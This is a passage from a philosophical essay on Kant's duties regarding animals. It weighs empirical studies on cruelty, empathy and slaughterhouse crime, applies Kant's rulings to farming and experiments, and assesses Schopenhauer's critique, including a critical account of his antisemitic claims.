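The spillover reading also faces a difficulty here if it implies that a cruel man who never hurts a person does wrong in the same way as a drunk driver who gets home safely. Drinking causes the danger on the road, but some of the extra risk in the example belongs to men who would have been violent whatever they did to animals. If cruelty causes only part of the increase from 4% to 9%, the comparison with drunk driving is weak, at least for a person who has hurt an animal once or twice. It may hold for those who do so often, since most of the studies group together everyone who has ever abused an animal and so provide little evidence about persistent torturers.

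### Does cruelty dull sympathy?

The cultivation reading depends on evidence about sympathy, and there is less of that than of evidence about crime. Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen asked their Finnish pupils how they felt about people hurting animals. Among pupils who had never hurt an animal, 1% said that it was fun or that the animals deserved it, and 11% said they didn't know. Among those who had, the figures were 19% and 46%. Kant would predict this difference, but it would also appear if children who were already unsympathetic were more likely to hurt animals. About a third of the pupils who had hurt an animal still said that it made them sad.

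*Factors that distinguish aggression toward animals from other antisocial behaviors*, a study of a community sample, found that people who had seen animals killed in childhood were more likely to abuse animals later, and that low empathy with animals helped to explain why. This gives some support to Kant's remark that getting used to the sight of death hardens people, although the study can't rule out that these people came from rougher homes.

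The same study casts doubt on Kant's assumption that sympathy for animals and sympathy for people are a single capacity. The animal abusers had less empathy with animals than people who had committed other offences, so sympathy for animals can apparently survive in people who behave badly in other ways.

Patterson-Kane and Piper give more examples of people whose sympathy extends to some beings but not others. According to research they cite, many serial killers lack compassion only for the kind of person they kill. Some British teenagers who admitted to hating and harming cats also said, "I'd kill anyone who harmed my dog." In a study by the sociologist Clifton Flynn, hunters scored about the same as non-hunters on measures of empathy. These examples make Svoboda's imaginary man, who tortures kittens and treats people perfectly well, seem somewhat less far-fetched. The hunters are the most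 useful case because they kill animals regularly and have ordinary feelings for people. But most hunters try to kill quickly and don't enjoy the animal's pain, so Kant could say that they are not being cruel and that he never expected hunting to damage their feelings for people as cruelty would.

### Does kindness spread?

Ascione tested the effects of teaching children to be kind to animals, since nobody can run an experiment that teaches them to be cruel. His trial, published in 1992 as *Enhancing Children's Attitudes about the Humane Treatment of Animals*, involved 32 American primary school classes. Some classes had lessons on the humane treatment of animals throughout the school year and the rest did not. The children filled in questionnaires at the beginning and end of the year. Among the fourth-graders, who were about ten years old, those who had taken the lessons ended up with kinder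 attitudes to animals than the others and scored higher on a measure of empathy with people. The results for younger children were mixed.

Ascione and Claudia Weber tested the fourth-graders again a year later and reported in 1996 that the children who had taken the lessons still scored higher on both measures. This is probably the most direct support any study gives to Kant's idea that people practise on animals the feelings they need for one another. But the children described their own feelings, and after a year of lessons about kindness, a child knows what the teacher would like to hear. With 32 classes spread over four grades, only a few classes in each grade took the lessons, so one good teacher could have made much of the difference. Ascione also measured what the children said about empathy rather than how they treated each other in the playground.

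Living with animals doesn't seem to make children more empathetic by itself. Patterson-Kane and Piper cite a study by Beth Daly and Larry Morton, who found that children with pets were no more empathetic than children without them. This is compatible with Kant's view, which is about how people treat animals, since a child can own a rabbit for years while his mother feeds it.

Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson (2010), in *Exploring the Roots of Dehumanization*, studied beliefs about animals instead of behaviour toward them. In their first study, Canadian students who thought that humans and animals were more alike also tended to see immigrants as more fully human and to be less prejudiced against them. In the second, the researchers had students read short articles comparing humans and animals. Students who read that animals are similar to humans then showed more empathy with immigrants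 and less prejudice against them. Reading the reverse comparison, that humans are similar to animals, did not have this effect, apparently because it lowers one's opinion of people instead of raising one's opinion of animals.

The students in the second study did not choose their article, so this result avoids the problem of confounding. It also supports Kant's assumption that how people regard animals is connected with how they regard one another. But it concerns what students told researchers straight after reading an article, and nobody in the experiment did anything to an animal. Kant encouraged people to notice how closely animals resemble them, which is what worked in the experiment, but he also held that animals are things and differ entirely in rank from persons. If Costello and Hodson are right, teaching that difference in rank could undo some of the good that comes from noticing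 the resemblance.

### Slaughterhouses and county crime

The novelist Upton Sinclair wrote in *The Jungle* that men who crack the heads of animals all day get into the habit and practise on their friends and families. In *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009) used data on 581 rural US counties from 1994 to 2002 to test whether crime rose in a county when its slaughterhouses took on more workers. They allowed for unemployment, poverty, migration and the number of young men, since people often blame these for crime in slaughterhouse towns. They also looked at five other industries, including metal forging and industrial laundries, where the jobs are mostly similarly hard, dangerous and badly paid but don't involve killing.

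An average-sized slaughterhouse, with 175 workers, was associated with an increase from about 69 to about 72 on a combined scale of arrest rates, and from 115 to 120 on a similar scale of reported crimes. None of the five other industries had a significant effect on either scale. This comparison is the best part of the study because it makes low pay and dangerous, repetitive work less likely to explain the whole result.

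The results for particular crimes are much less consistent. From 1994 to 1997, higher slaughterhouse employment was associated with more arrests for violent crime, about 4% more for a slaughterhouse of average size. Over the whole period up to 2002, the association reversed, to about 10% fewer arrests for a slaughterhouse of that size. Arrests for rape rose over the whole period while reports of rape to the police fell. It is hard to see how slaughter work could make men commit more rapes and also cause fewer people to report them, unless something else, such as a change in policing, was involved.

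Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from the Census Bureau's decision to include small custom slaughterhouses in its statistics from 1998. This explanation is doubtful because the added businesses had only one to four employees each, and the study counts workers, not businesses. Average slaughterhouse employment per county rose only slightly, from 63 workers in 1997 to 65 in 1998.

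They also misstate the size of the effect. They write that 4,000 slaughterhouse workers would raise total arrests by about 2%, but the ratio in their results, compounded over 4,000 workers, gives a sixfold increase. A sixfold increase is not credible either, and the calculation mainly suggests that the model breaks down for very large plants.

A later study, *The Slaughterhouse, Social Disorganization, And Violent Crime In Rural Communities*, also found higher total arrest rates in rural counties that had a slaughterhouse. But county figures can't show who committed the crimes, as Fitzgerald and colleagues admit, and the people arrested may never have been inside a slaughterhouse. To find out whether the killing itself hardens people, researchers would have to measure workers' sympathy when they start the job and again some years later, and compare those who kill the animals with those who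 only pack the meat.

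## What the duties permit and forbid: killing, labour, experiments and farming

Kant ruled on killing, work, experiments and sport involving animals in a few lines of §17 (6:443) and a paragraph of the Collins notes (27:460). The philosopher Michael Cholbi expects modern readers to find these rulings plausible, and Camenzind points out that the gratitude Kant demands for an old horse or dog goes beyond any current welfare law. But Kant says little about how the rulings follow from the duty to preserve sympathy, and some of them follow only with an additional premise.

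### Kant's rulings

Kant permits people to kill animals if they do it quickly and without pain. He considers animals things, so killing them does not wrong them. The duty to preserve sympathy only limits how people may kill them. A man who kills a pig slowly dulls his sympathy because he has to carry on while he watches it suffer.

This works only if the killer sees the animal die. A trapper who sets a snare in the evening and collects a dead fox in the morning never sees it struggle, though it may have taken hours to die. To forbid the snare, Kant must add that people can damage their sympathy by causing pain they know about but do not see. He also has to assume that painless killing hardens nobody, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about English butchers.

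Kant lets people put animals to work within their strength, and adds in brackets that human beings have to put up with such work too. Chapsal Escudero (2024), in *Kant y el rol de la sensibilidad humana en el bienestar animal*, takes him to mean that the same limits apply to both, because an animal's tiredness is like ours. The duty to preserve sympathy explains why a carter shouldn't drive an exhausted horse up a hill, since he would have to ignore its exhaustion. But we also sympathise with misery, and an animal can be miserable without being exhausted. A donkey made miserable by walking in a circle all day to turn a mill may still be working within its strength. Kant's rule would then let the miller keep it there, even though he would have to ignore its misery as the carter ignores the horse's exhaustion.

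In §17, Kant calls agonizing experiments "for the sake of mere speculation" abhorrent when researchers could reach the same end without them. It isn't clear whether an experiment must be both speculative and avoidable to be wrong. Suppose a physiologist is simply curious how long a dog can live without water, and can find out only by trying it. On a strict reading, the sentence doesn't condemn him. Kant is firmer about idle experiments in his lectures, where he never accepts cruelty to animals as a game. He admits there that anatomists who experiment on living animals are being cruel, but he accepts this because they have a good purpose and animals are man's instruments.

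The ruling on experiments is the hardest to derive from sympathy. An anatomist who cuts open a conscious dog has to ignore its screams whether he is looking for a cure or amusing himself. Kant could reply that a man who reluctantly hurts a dog to help patients is still acting on his sympathy for them. If that isn't enough to protect his sympathy, Kant would have to say that the benefit outweighs the damage to it, which is an odd claim about a strict duty to oneself. In another paper, Camenzind argues instead that agonizing experiments are wrong even when they serve a morally required purpose, because they violate a perfect duty to oneself.

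Camenzind also compares Kant's ruling with the "three Rs" that William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959, and that the law now often requires. Researchers should replace animals where another method exists, reduce the number they use, and refine their procedures to cause as little harm as possible. Kant clearly anticipates the first of these. But he doesn't mention the number of animals, and his argument gives him little reason to, since using sixty mice may damage a researcher's sympathy no more than using fifty. The ruling applies best to cosmetics testing, a case that Chapsal Escudero raises. Its purpose is frivolous and companies can develop make-up without hurting animals, so it fails on both counts.

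Scholars disagree about what Kant said on sport. Cholbi cites the lecture as a ban on killing animals merely for sport, while Camenzind connects the phrase *als ein Spiel*, "as a game", with experiments. Camenzind's reading fits the context better, because Kant is contrasting play with the anatomist's good purpose. The objection to experimenting on animals as a game would also count against a cockfight, where the spectators enjoy watching the birds hurt each other. It is less clear that it counts against a hunter who kills a deer with one shot, as quickly as Kant requires, and takes no pleasure in its pain. To condemn the hunter, Kant needs the further premise that killing an animal requires a serious purpose.

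Svoboda's principle about unnecessary harm would cover most of these cases, since he thinks that painful killing, overwork and frivolous experiments all cause such harm. The principle explains Kant's prohibitions well, but it may forbid some things that Kant permits, because Kant allows painless killing without asking what it is for. Chapsal Escudero agrees with the philosopher Matthew Altman that Kant's position ultimately leads to a vegetarian diet. That follows only if a painless death counts as a harm, which Kant gives no sign of accepting, or if nobody can in practice produce meat without causing pain, which depends on the farm and the slaughterhouse.

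### Where the animal's good and ours come apart

Even if Kant can derive all his rulings, they protect animals only as far as what is good for an animal is also good for the person dealing with it. Müller sets this out in a table of what is good, neutral or bad for animals on one side, and for our sympathy, gratitude and other natural capacities that help us be moral on the other. On Müller's account, Kant can encourage only what is good for these capacities and discourage only what is bad for them. The version below leaves out the row for what is neutral for animals and fills in the rest, mostly with cases that Müller discusses.

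| | Good for our moral capacities | Neutral for them | Bad for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good for animals** | Acting on sympathy; being grateful to an old horse | A forgotten standing order to a donkey sanctuary | Facing the full extent of animal suffering |
| **Bad for animals** | Enjoying a frightened cat's "smile"; sacrificing a bull out of gratitude | Buying meat without seeing how the animal lived; killing with regret to earn a living | Torturing a dog; being ungrateful to it |

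Kant's examples come from the top left and the bottom right, where the two kinds of good agree. Müller thinks that most of the harm people now do to animals belongs in the bottom middle. Billions of animals suffer and die each year, mostly without anyone being cruel, in an economic system that keeps consumers, investors and many workers from seeing what happens. A woman who picks up a packet of sausages in a supermarket sees no pig and hears no screams. She has no sympathy to suppress, so buying the sausages doesn't damage her sympathy. Kant could condemn her for ignoring suffering she was aware of, but Müller stresses that she never becomes aware of it.

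Müller imagines a slaughterhouse worker who sees the animals and is sorry for them, but has a living to earn and believes that people need the meat. He takes no pleasure in the killing and would still help a suffering person, or a suffering animal he met outside work. Müller concludes that the worker is neither cruel nor hardening himself, and that Kant can object only once the worker's regret begins to fade.

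This seems hasty, because Müller himself says that we must act on our sympathy if we want to keep it. A worker who feels sorry for hundreds of animals a day and kills them all is practising not acting on his sympathy. He may be able to confine this habit to his job, as Müller supposes, but the studies of crime in slaughterhouse counties can't show whether real workers do.

Müller supports his verdict on the worker with a remark by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that almost any legitimate and non-trivial motive separates an act from a generally cruel or insensitive disposition. A man who kicks a dog for fun shows that he is cruel, but one who hurts a dog while setting its broken leg, or castrates a calf because his job requires it, may be kind in the rest of his life. If Carruthers is right, an argument about character gives grounds for condemning very little of what people do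 to animals, since most people do it for money, food or medicine.

As a reading of Kant, though, Carruthers's point conflicts with Kant's ban on overworking horses, which people do to earn money, an ordinary motive. Kant must think that someone can dull his sympathy by ignoring an animal's distress even for a respectable reason. Carruthers could still be right about human psychology, but then Kant's ban on overwork would lose its support.

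Müller traces the remaining cases to a break in the sequence from seeing that an animal is suffering, to feeling sympathy, to intending to help. In the case of the cat's "smile", the perception is wrong, and in compassion fatigue, the sympathy fails. A priest who sacrifices a bull to thank the gods may see the bull correctly, but his intention has nothing to do with its suffering, and he strengthens his gratitude by killing it.

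Müller adds that people who look closely at how others treat animals may come to despise humanity. Since Kant warns against misanthropy, Müller thinks Kant would have to advise us not to look, even where looking would help the animals. This problem arises mainly for people who immerse themselves in the subject. Someone who spends Saturday mornings at an animal shelter is unlikely to come to hate humanity, and Kant encouraged his readers to visit sickrooms although they would find it painful. But how much the volunteer should see would still depend on her own state, however many animals needed her.

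### How much a stronger reading can demand

Kantians who want the duties to demand more have mostly focused on the supermarket customer. According to Müller, Lara Denis holds that we have an imperfect duty to stay informed about how our actions affect others. Dan Egonsson, whom Chapsal Escudero cites, similarly argues that people who object to the mistreatment of animals ought to find out whether the animals they eat died violently. On this view, the customer's ignorance doesn't excuse her, because she should have informed herself.

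For Svoboda, relieving animals' suffering is only one of many ways to become more virtuous, so the customer could do enough by visiting a lonely neighbour every week, without ever thinking about pigs. Svoboda's ban on unnecessary harm is stricter, but it covers only harm that people knowingly cause, and the customer doesn't know she is causing any. The ban can apply to her only if she also has something like Denis's duty.

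Müller replies that a duty to pay attention to animals has no basis in Kant's theory. We should look carefully at another person's suffering because we may have a duty to relieve it, and we can't do that if we mistake his pain for joy. On Kant's theory we have no such duty to an animal, so we need only respond in the right way to whatever suffering we happen to notice, whether or not we have read the animal correctly.

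Denis could answer that attention is a single habit, so people who avoid looking at animals will become careless with one another. This is the old claim about sympathy applied to attention, where it is less plausible. Most people have never looked inside a slaughterhouse, and that doesn't seem to make them less attentive to their friends.

Kant's account of honesty may be a better basis for the duty. In §9 of the Doctrine of Virtue, he says that a person who lies to himself violates a duty to himself. A man who suspects that the pigs had a bad life, and avoids finding out so that he can go on enjoying sausages, comes close to lying to himself. He therefore has a reason to find out that doesn't depend on owing the pigs anything. The argument doesn't apply to a customer who has never wondered about the pigs, and honesty alone doesn't require the man to stop buying sausages once he has found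 out.

Some defenders of Kant say his theory already demands about as much as its modern rivals. According to Camenzind, Altman finds no contradiction between Kant's practical conclusions and those of animal rights and animal welfare theories, and Federica Basaglia thinks Kant is about as strict on animal experiments as the utilitarian Peter Singer. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on everyone's interests, and Singer counts animals' interests equally with ours.

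Camenzind thinks both comparisons fail. Tom Regan's theory gives animals rights to life and bodily integrity, so it requires people to become vegan and to end animal farming, recreational hunting and invasive experiments. Kant permits painless slaughter, and even painful experiments if they have a good purpose. Singer permits some experiments, but only after weighing the animals' suffering against the benefit to people, which Kant never requires.

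Suppose researchers could develop a treatment for a rare and painful skin disease, but only by keeping 200 monkeys in severe pain for several months. Kant would ask whether the treatment is important, whether the researchers could develop it another way, and whether they are causing more pain than necessary. If the experiment passes these tests, he has no further objection. Singer would also ask whether helping a small number of patients is worth so much pain, and he might well stop the experiment, while Regan would forbid it from the start.

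Denis claimed that Kant goes further than utilitarians in one respect, because he recognizes duties regarding insects. Camenzind answers that utilitarians now have reason to take insects seriously too, because some research since then suggests that insects can feel. He adds that the worm Leibniz carefully put back has no moral importance of its own for Kant.

The strong reading also requires the duties to have some weight against other duties. Because §17 appears among the perfect duties to oneself, Baranzke infers that Kant set a very high value on treating animals morally. Müller objects that perfect duties aren't more important than imperfect ones, and that the duty to practise sympathy is imperfect anyway. He concludes that this duty must give way whenever fulfilling it would reduce other people's happiness, even if they would lose only the pleasure of a meal.

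Müller may be right about practising sympathy, but his conclusion doesn't extend to the ban on cruelty. Perfect duties to oneself restrict what people may do to please others. Kant would not let a man lie to make his friends happy, and if cruelty violates a duty of the same kind, the man is also forbidden to torment a cat to entertain them. The strong reading therefore has some force against cruelty, but much less against a farmer who isn't cruel and is producing food that people want.

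### Two farms

Wilson (2023) defends Kant in *Kant, anthropocentrism, and animal welfare* with the example of a dairy farm. She argues that two duties protect the cow. The farmer owes it to himself to stay humane, and he owes it to other people to promote their happiness, which includes giving them good milk. A cow under stress doesn't release oxytocin, the hormone that makes her let down her milk, so the farmer has to keep her calm. Sand bedding is comfortable for her and keeps her udder clean, which makes the milk better for the people who drink it.

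Wilson thinks the farmer may take the calf away at birth, because she reads the research as showing that neither cow nor calf suffers significantly if they are separated before they bond. She also thinks the farmer may send the cow to slaughter when it no longer gives enough milk, because the cow probably has no idea of the future it is losing and the farmer has to make a living.

Slaughtering a cow that has given milk for years is hard to reconcile with what Kant says about old animals, since she has served her owner at least as well as a carthorse has. Wilson's reason for getting rid of her is roughly the one Kant calls small-minded in a master who turns out his old dog. But Kant also permits farmers to kill animals for food, so the two parts of his view conflict here.

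Wilson's argument from the quality of the milk also depends on frightened cows giving less milk or worse milk. If fear had no such effect, the duty to the people who drink the milk would not protect the cows. Wilson limits her argument to dairy cows, and it is much less persuasive for chickens.

Suppose a farmer keeps 100,000 broilers, chickens raised for meat, in four large sheds. Breeders have selected the birds to grow so fast that they reach slaughter weight in six weeks, and some become too heavy for their legs. Machines bring food and water. The farmer walks through the sheds every day, kills the birds that can no longer walk and takes away the dead ones.

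On the weak reading, Kant forbids only what dulls the sympathy of the person who does it. The farmer does nothing wrong as long as he still minds seeing a lame chicken and kills it quickly. If he learns to step over lame birds without noticing them, he violates a duty to himself. The breeder who picked this strain from a table of weights and the customer who buys the meat have seen no suffering, so neither has done anything wrong. If the farmer installed cameras and a machine to do his daily round, nobody would have to look at a lame chicken, and Kant would have less to object to, although just as many chickens would be lame.

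On the strong reading, people must not knowingly cause unnecessary harm, and must make some effort to find out what harm they cause. Chapsal Escudero is confident that Kant would condemn factory farms, and Cholbi notes that Egonsson and Denis also think Kant's position condemns them. Whether Kant's position condemns this farm depends on the alternatives. If the farmer could make a living from a slower-growing breed with sound legs, the lameness is unnecessary and he is wrong to cause it. The same is true of the breeder, and of a customer who could easily find out about the birds and can afford the more expensive meat. Cameras would not excuse any of them. But the farmer could still kill all the slower-growing birds at ten weeks if he did it painlessly.

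The strong reading gives the more believable verdict, but it relies heavily on the word "unnecessary". Slower-growing chickens eat more before slaughter, so they cost more. Whether a family should pay three euros extra to keep a chicken from going lame depends on how bad the lameness is compared with the loss of three euros. Singer can make that comparison because he counts the chicken's suffering directly. Kant never weighs an animal's pain against a human benefit in his rulings, so a Kantian who condemns the farm has to justify the weighing in some other way.

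## Schopenhauer's critique

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), a German philosopher who adopted much of Kant's metaphysics but rejected his ethics, thought that an animal's pain counts directly. He argued for this in *On the Basis of Morality*, an essay he entered in a competition that the Royal Danish Society of Sciences announced in 1837. His was the only entry, but the Society refused him the prize in 1840, partly because he had been rude about famous philosophers. He published the essay in 1841 and enlarged it for a second edition in 1860, and Arthur Bullock's English translation, *The Basis of Morality*, appeared in 1903. According to Baranzke, animal ethicists have repeated Schopenhauer's objections to Kant since the essay appeared.

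### Pity as practice

In §8, Schopenhauer quotes Kant's claims that animals are things and that cruelty to them is wrong because it dulls a person's sympathy. He concludes that, for Kant, we should pity animals only as practice for pitying people, with the animal serving as a "pathological phantom", a sort of dummy on which to exercise our feelings. Schopenhauer finds this view revolting and says it leaves animals to vivisection, deer-stalking and bull-fights, and to carters who whip them to death in front of loaded quarry carts.

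Schopenhauer's accusation about the carters is unfair. He quotes Kant's sentence on cruelty but leaves out the lines after it, where Kant forbids people to work animals beyond their strength, so Kant would condemn the carter too. Schopenhauer's objection to Kant's reason for condemning the carter is stronger. On Kant's account, the carter wrongs himself, and the horse's pain matters only because of what ignoring it does to the carter.

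Schopenhauer also attacks the idea of an "end in itself", which Kant uses to separate persons from things. He says that an end is something somebody wants, so an "end in itself" makes no more sense than an "uncle in itself". But Kant explains in the *Groundwork* (4:437) that he means a being against whom nobody may act, not a goal that someone tries to bring about. A person can respect a stranger in this way without wanting anything from him.

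Schopenhauer also rejects Kant's claim that morality is for rational beings in general. He argues that we know reason only in human beings and so have no right to invent a wider class of rational beings, and he suspects that Kant was thinking of "the dear cherubim". This argument is weak, because people who had seen only birds fly could still ask whether anything else might. A harder question for Kant is why the ability to reason should decide whose pain matters in its own right.

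### The attack on duties to oneself

Kant bases his ban on cruelty to animals on a duty to oneself, so the ban would lose its support if there were no such duties. Schopenhauer argues in §5 that there are none, because they would have to be duties of either right or love, and neither is possible. A duty of right forbids injustice, and nobody can do himself an injustice, since he consents to whatever he does to himself. A duty of love would require people to love themselves, which they do anyway. He points out that Christians are taught to love their neighbours as themselves, but nobody has to teach them to love themselves as they love their neighbours. Kant had also written that what everyone inevitably wants can't be a duty.

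The argument from love counts against a duty to pursue one's own happiness. It doesn't affect the duty to look after one's moral capacities, because someone who loves himself can still let his sympathy weaken, and may even be more comfortable without it.

The argument from right is better, since it raises the old problem of whether people can release themselves from duties to themselves. Kant's answer depends on reason having authority over the will, but Schopenhauer thinks reason is subordinate to the will. If Schopenhauer is right, Kant has to base duties regarding animals on duties to other people, as he did in his lectures, and then he faces all the difficulties of the spillover reading.

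Schopenhauer's own definition of duty would also seem to leave people with few duties to dogs. In §17, he defines a duty as an action that wrongs somebody if the agent merely fails to do it, and he thinks nearly all duties come from agreements, which dogs can't make. A doctor, for example, has a duty to his patient because he has taken him on. The main exception is parents' duty to their children, who didn't exist when the parents incurred it. On this definition, gratitude isn't a duty even between people, so Schopenhauer can't demand it for an old horse as strictly as Kant does.

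Schopenhauer thinks that people can wrong someone without breaking a duty. In *Schopenhauer on the Rights of Animals*, Puryear reconstructs this view. To wrong a being is to thwart its will, for instance by hurting it, from a motive that puts one's own well-being above that being's. So a man who accidentally treads on a cat's tail thwarts its will but doesn't wrong it. A being has rights against whatever would wrong it. Animals want things, and people can wrong them by thwarting what they want, so animals have rights even though they can't claim or understand them.

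### Compassion as the source of morality

Schopenhauer wants to explain what moves people when they act well. He doesn't think philosophers can tell people what they ought to do, because he thinks "ought" makes sense only where someone threatens punishment or promises a reward. He accuses Kant of taking the form of the Ten Commandments and leaving out the God who gave them.

In §16, Schopenhauer finds the source of good actions by elimination. Nobody acts without a motive, and every motive concerns somebody's well-being or suffering. Acting for one's own well-being is egoism, which has no moral worth, and acting to make someone else suffer is malice, which is worse. The only motive left is a direct concern for another's well-being, which he calls compassion.

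Schopenhauer counts even a man's effort to perfect his own character as egoism. So a master who looks after his old dog to preserve his own humane qualities does nothing of moral worth, however much the dog benefits. In answering the charge of selfishness, Svoboda comes close to conceding Schopenhauer's point, because the answer requires the master to care about the dog for its own sake.

Schopenhauer holds that when we feel compassion, we are always aware that the suffering is someone else's. He is objecting to Cassina, whose 1788 treatise on compassion explained it as imagining that another's pain is one's own. A woman who pities a dog with a broken leg feels bad about the pain as the dog's, without imagining that her own leg hurts, and it moves her to act as her own pain would.

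Schopenhauer thinks that only suffering has this direct effect, and that other people's happiness leaves us indifferent unless we already have some tie to them. This makes his compassion narrower than Kant's sympathy, which includes sharing in joy. He distinguishes two degrees of compassion. The lower restrains people from causing harm, and he calls the resulting virtue justice. The higher moves them to help, and he calls that virtue loving-kindness.

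In §19, Schopenhauer gives nine confirmations that compassion is the true moral incentive, and the seventh is that it protects animals as well as people. He argues that humans and animals share the same will to live and differ only in intellect, which depends on the size of the brain. He reminds those who look down on dogs that dogs, like them, were suckled by their mothers. He adds that people who beat a dog in a bad temper feel the same remorse as when they wrong a person.

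His best example is William Harris, who hunted in Africa in 1836 and 1837. Harris shot his first elephant, a female, and went back the next morning to find her. The other elephants had fled, but her calf had spent the night beside her body. It came up to the hunters and put its trunk around them, and Harris wrote that he felt as if he had committed a murder.

Kant could say that Harris felt real remorse but was mistaken about whom he had wronged, so the example won't persuade anyone who accepts Kant's account of the amphiboly. But it does show an advantage of Schopenhauer's theory, since Schopenhauer can take the remorse at face value and doesn't have to explain why so many decent people make the same mistake.

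### The metaphysics behind compassion

Schopenhauer considers it a mystery that one being's pain can move another so directly, and he tries to explain it in §22. Kant had taught that space and time belong to the way we perceive things, not to things as they are in themselves. Schopenhauer argues that there can be many things only if they exist in different places or at different times. He concludes that, apart from our way of perceiving, there is only one being, which he calls the will. The woman and the dog are two appearances of it. A compassionate person senses this, and Schopenhauer expresses it with the Sanskrit formula *tat tvam asi*, "that art thou".

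Philosophers have found serious problems with this explanation, and Welchman discusses some of them in *Schopenhauer's Moral Philosophy*. Space and time might be features both of our perception and of things in themselves. August Becker, a follower of Schopenhauer, saw that if the woman and the dog are really one being, she is helping herself, and her kindness looks like egoism. The explanation also fits badly with the reply to Cassina, which depends on her knowing that the dog is somebody else. A stone is also an appearance of the same will, so the unity of the woman and the dog can't explain why we pity dogs and not stones.

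Schopenhauer treats his metaphysics as an appendix, and people feel compassion whether or not his explanation of it is right. But Marshall, in *Schopenhauer and Non-Cognitivist Moral Realism*, places at the core of Schopenhauer's view the claim that compassion, unlike egoism, comes from insight into how things really are. If the metaphysics is wrong and the woman and the dog are two separate beings, the egoist who ignores the dog need not be wrong about what exists, and Schopenhauer needs another reason for preferring compassion.

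### The charge against Judaism

Schopenhauer blames Judaism for the belief that people have no duties to animals. This historical claim is his own, and he makes it in antisemitic language. *Confirmations of the Expounded Basis of Morality*, a new translation of the passage on animals in §19, marks differences between editions. In 1841 he wrote that the source of the belief "may perhaps lie in Judaism", and he later dropped the "perhaps". In the later text he also used an old slander, claiming that only people drugged by a "Jewish stench" could fail to see that humans and animals are essentially the same.

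Schopenhauer's history is poor as well as prejudiced. He admits that Christian morality ignores animals, but he blames this on Christianity's having grown up on Jewish soil and traces what he likes in it to India. Yet Maimonides based his condemnation of cruelty on Jewish law, while the Christian Augustine dismissed animals' pain. Pessis (2024), in *Sobre el valor ético de la compasión*, adds that Schopenhauer knew a good deal about Asian religions for a European of his time but also exaggerated and made mistakes.

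Kant did draw on Genesis when he imagined the first man claiming a sheep's pelt. But Genesis is Christian scripture too, and the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. Schopenhauer's philosophical argument requires only that animals suffer, that their suffering can move people directly, and that acting from this motive has moral worth. None of these claims depends on anything about Judaism.

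### Meat, work and experiments

Despite his attack on Kant, Schopenhauer says in §19 that compassion for animals doesn't require people to give up meat. He thinks that the capacity for pain increases with intelligence, so people, especially in the cold north, would suffer more without meat than animals do from a quick death they don't foresee. He says slaughterers should use chloroform to make this death easier, advice he must have added for the second edition, since doctors began using chloroform as an anaesthetic only in 1847. He also lets people make animals work, and considers this cruel only when the work is excessive.

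Kant likewise permits killing animals quickly and painlessly and making them work within their strength. Schopenhauer is probably stricter about experiments, since Puryear reports that Schopenhauer considered vivisection wrong, especially on higher animals.

Kant and Schopenhauer reach similar rulings, but new facts affect those rulings differently. Schopenhauer permits eating meat because he thinks people in the north can't survive without it. People in Hamburg can now buy lentils all winter, so his reason no longer applies to them, whereas Kant's permission never depended on their needing meat. Schopenhauer could also condemn the chicken farmer for making his birds lame without asking what this does to the farmer's character.

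Schopenhauer's comparison of suffering is questionable, since a clever man's toothache doesn't obviously hurt more than a stupid man's. Intelligence may let people suffer in more ways, such as through dread and regret, but that doesn't make an animal's physical pain slight. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with his account of wronging. On that account, killing a pig for food should wrong the pig, because it thwarts the pig's will and puts the eater's well-being first. Puryear therefore adds the condition that thwarting a being doesn't wrong it if this reduces suffering overall. But Schopenhauer usually judges actions by their motives, not by how much suffering they cause or prevent in total.

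The two philosophers differ more clearly about the law. Kant makes the ban on cruelty a duty of virtue, which the state can't impose. Schopenhauer treats not harming others as a duty of justice, which he thinks the state can enforce. He praises England for punishing people who mistreat animals, even their own, and reports with approval that police in Birmingham arrested 84 people at a dog-baiting in 1839, roped them together and marched them to the magistrates.

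### Replies on Kant's behalf

If Kant's ban on cruelty to animals is a perfect duty to oneself, as Baranzke argues, "practice" is a misleading word for it. A man who refrains from blinding himself is keeping his sight, not practising seeing, and a man who refrains from cruelty likewise keeps something he has a strict duty to preserve. But this answers only half of Schopenhauer's complaint, because even if the duty is as strict as any in Kant's system, the horse's pain still matters only through its effect on the person who causes it.

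Kant's defenders can also say that compassion is too unreliable to support morality. Pessis points out that festivals where people eat dogs horrify Westerners who feel little for the cows, pigs and chickens they eat. She thinks getting to know all these animals would only partly correct the bias. Schopenhauer himself observes in §19 that cheating a poor man troubles our conscience more than cheating a rich one, and that cheating the treasury troubles it least, because nobody can pity the treasury. He takes this as proof that morality comes from compassion, but someone who thinks tax fraud is seriously wrong could take it as proof that compassion isn't enough.

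Schopenhauer anticipates part of the objection. He says in §17 that a just person doesn't need to feel compassion each time she acts. She learns once and for all that injustice hurts people, adopts the principle of harming no one, and keeps to it even when she feels no compassion. He compares such principles to the gall-bladder, which stores what the liver produces. This brings him closer to Kant than he admits, though he still thinks the principle gets its moral force from compassion. The principle could guide a shopper in a supermarket, where she sees no pig to pity, but only if she has already understood how pigs live.

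Schopenhauer has less to offer a carter who feels nothing for his horse. Since he thinks character is inborn and unalterable, he can call the carter a bad man but can't expect to improve him. Kant thinks people can strengthen their sympathy by watching animals, and Pessis considers this a practical advantage of Kant's view. She concludes that ethics needs both compassion and principles, because nobody can summon compassion at will. This seems right, and it counts against Schopenhauer's claim that compassion is the only moral motive.

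A deeper objection is that Schopenhauer assumes his own ethics to refute Kant's. His argument by elimination starts from the premise that every motive concerns somebody's well-being or suffering. Kant denies this, because he thinks people can act from respect for the moral law. Anyone who grants the premise has already given up Kant's view, so the argument can't show that Kant was wrong. The charge that a man who looks after his own moral capacities is an egoist depends on the same premise.

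The complaint about practice doesn't depend on that premise. Someone can believe that a horse's pain is itself a reason not to whip it and that people sometimes act well from duty alone. Shapshay (2017) thinks that Schopenhauer's ethics, after significant reconstruction, is attractive today because it takes the moral status of animals seriously. The reconstruction would have to leave out the single will, and probably also the claim that only compassion has moral worth.

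Schopenhauer's distinction between breaking a duty and doing a wrong also holds up, and it bears directly on §16. Kant's premise that a duty to someone is a constraint by that person's will is most plausible for debts and promises, which the other person can cancel. Schopenhauer treats these as a special case because they depend on agreements, whereas injuring someone is wrong without any agreement. If he is right, a man who whips a horse might still wrong the horse even if Kant showed that nobody owes it anything.

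## Whether the animal itself is wronged, and how later Kantians answer

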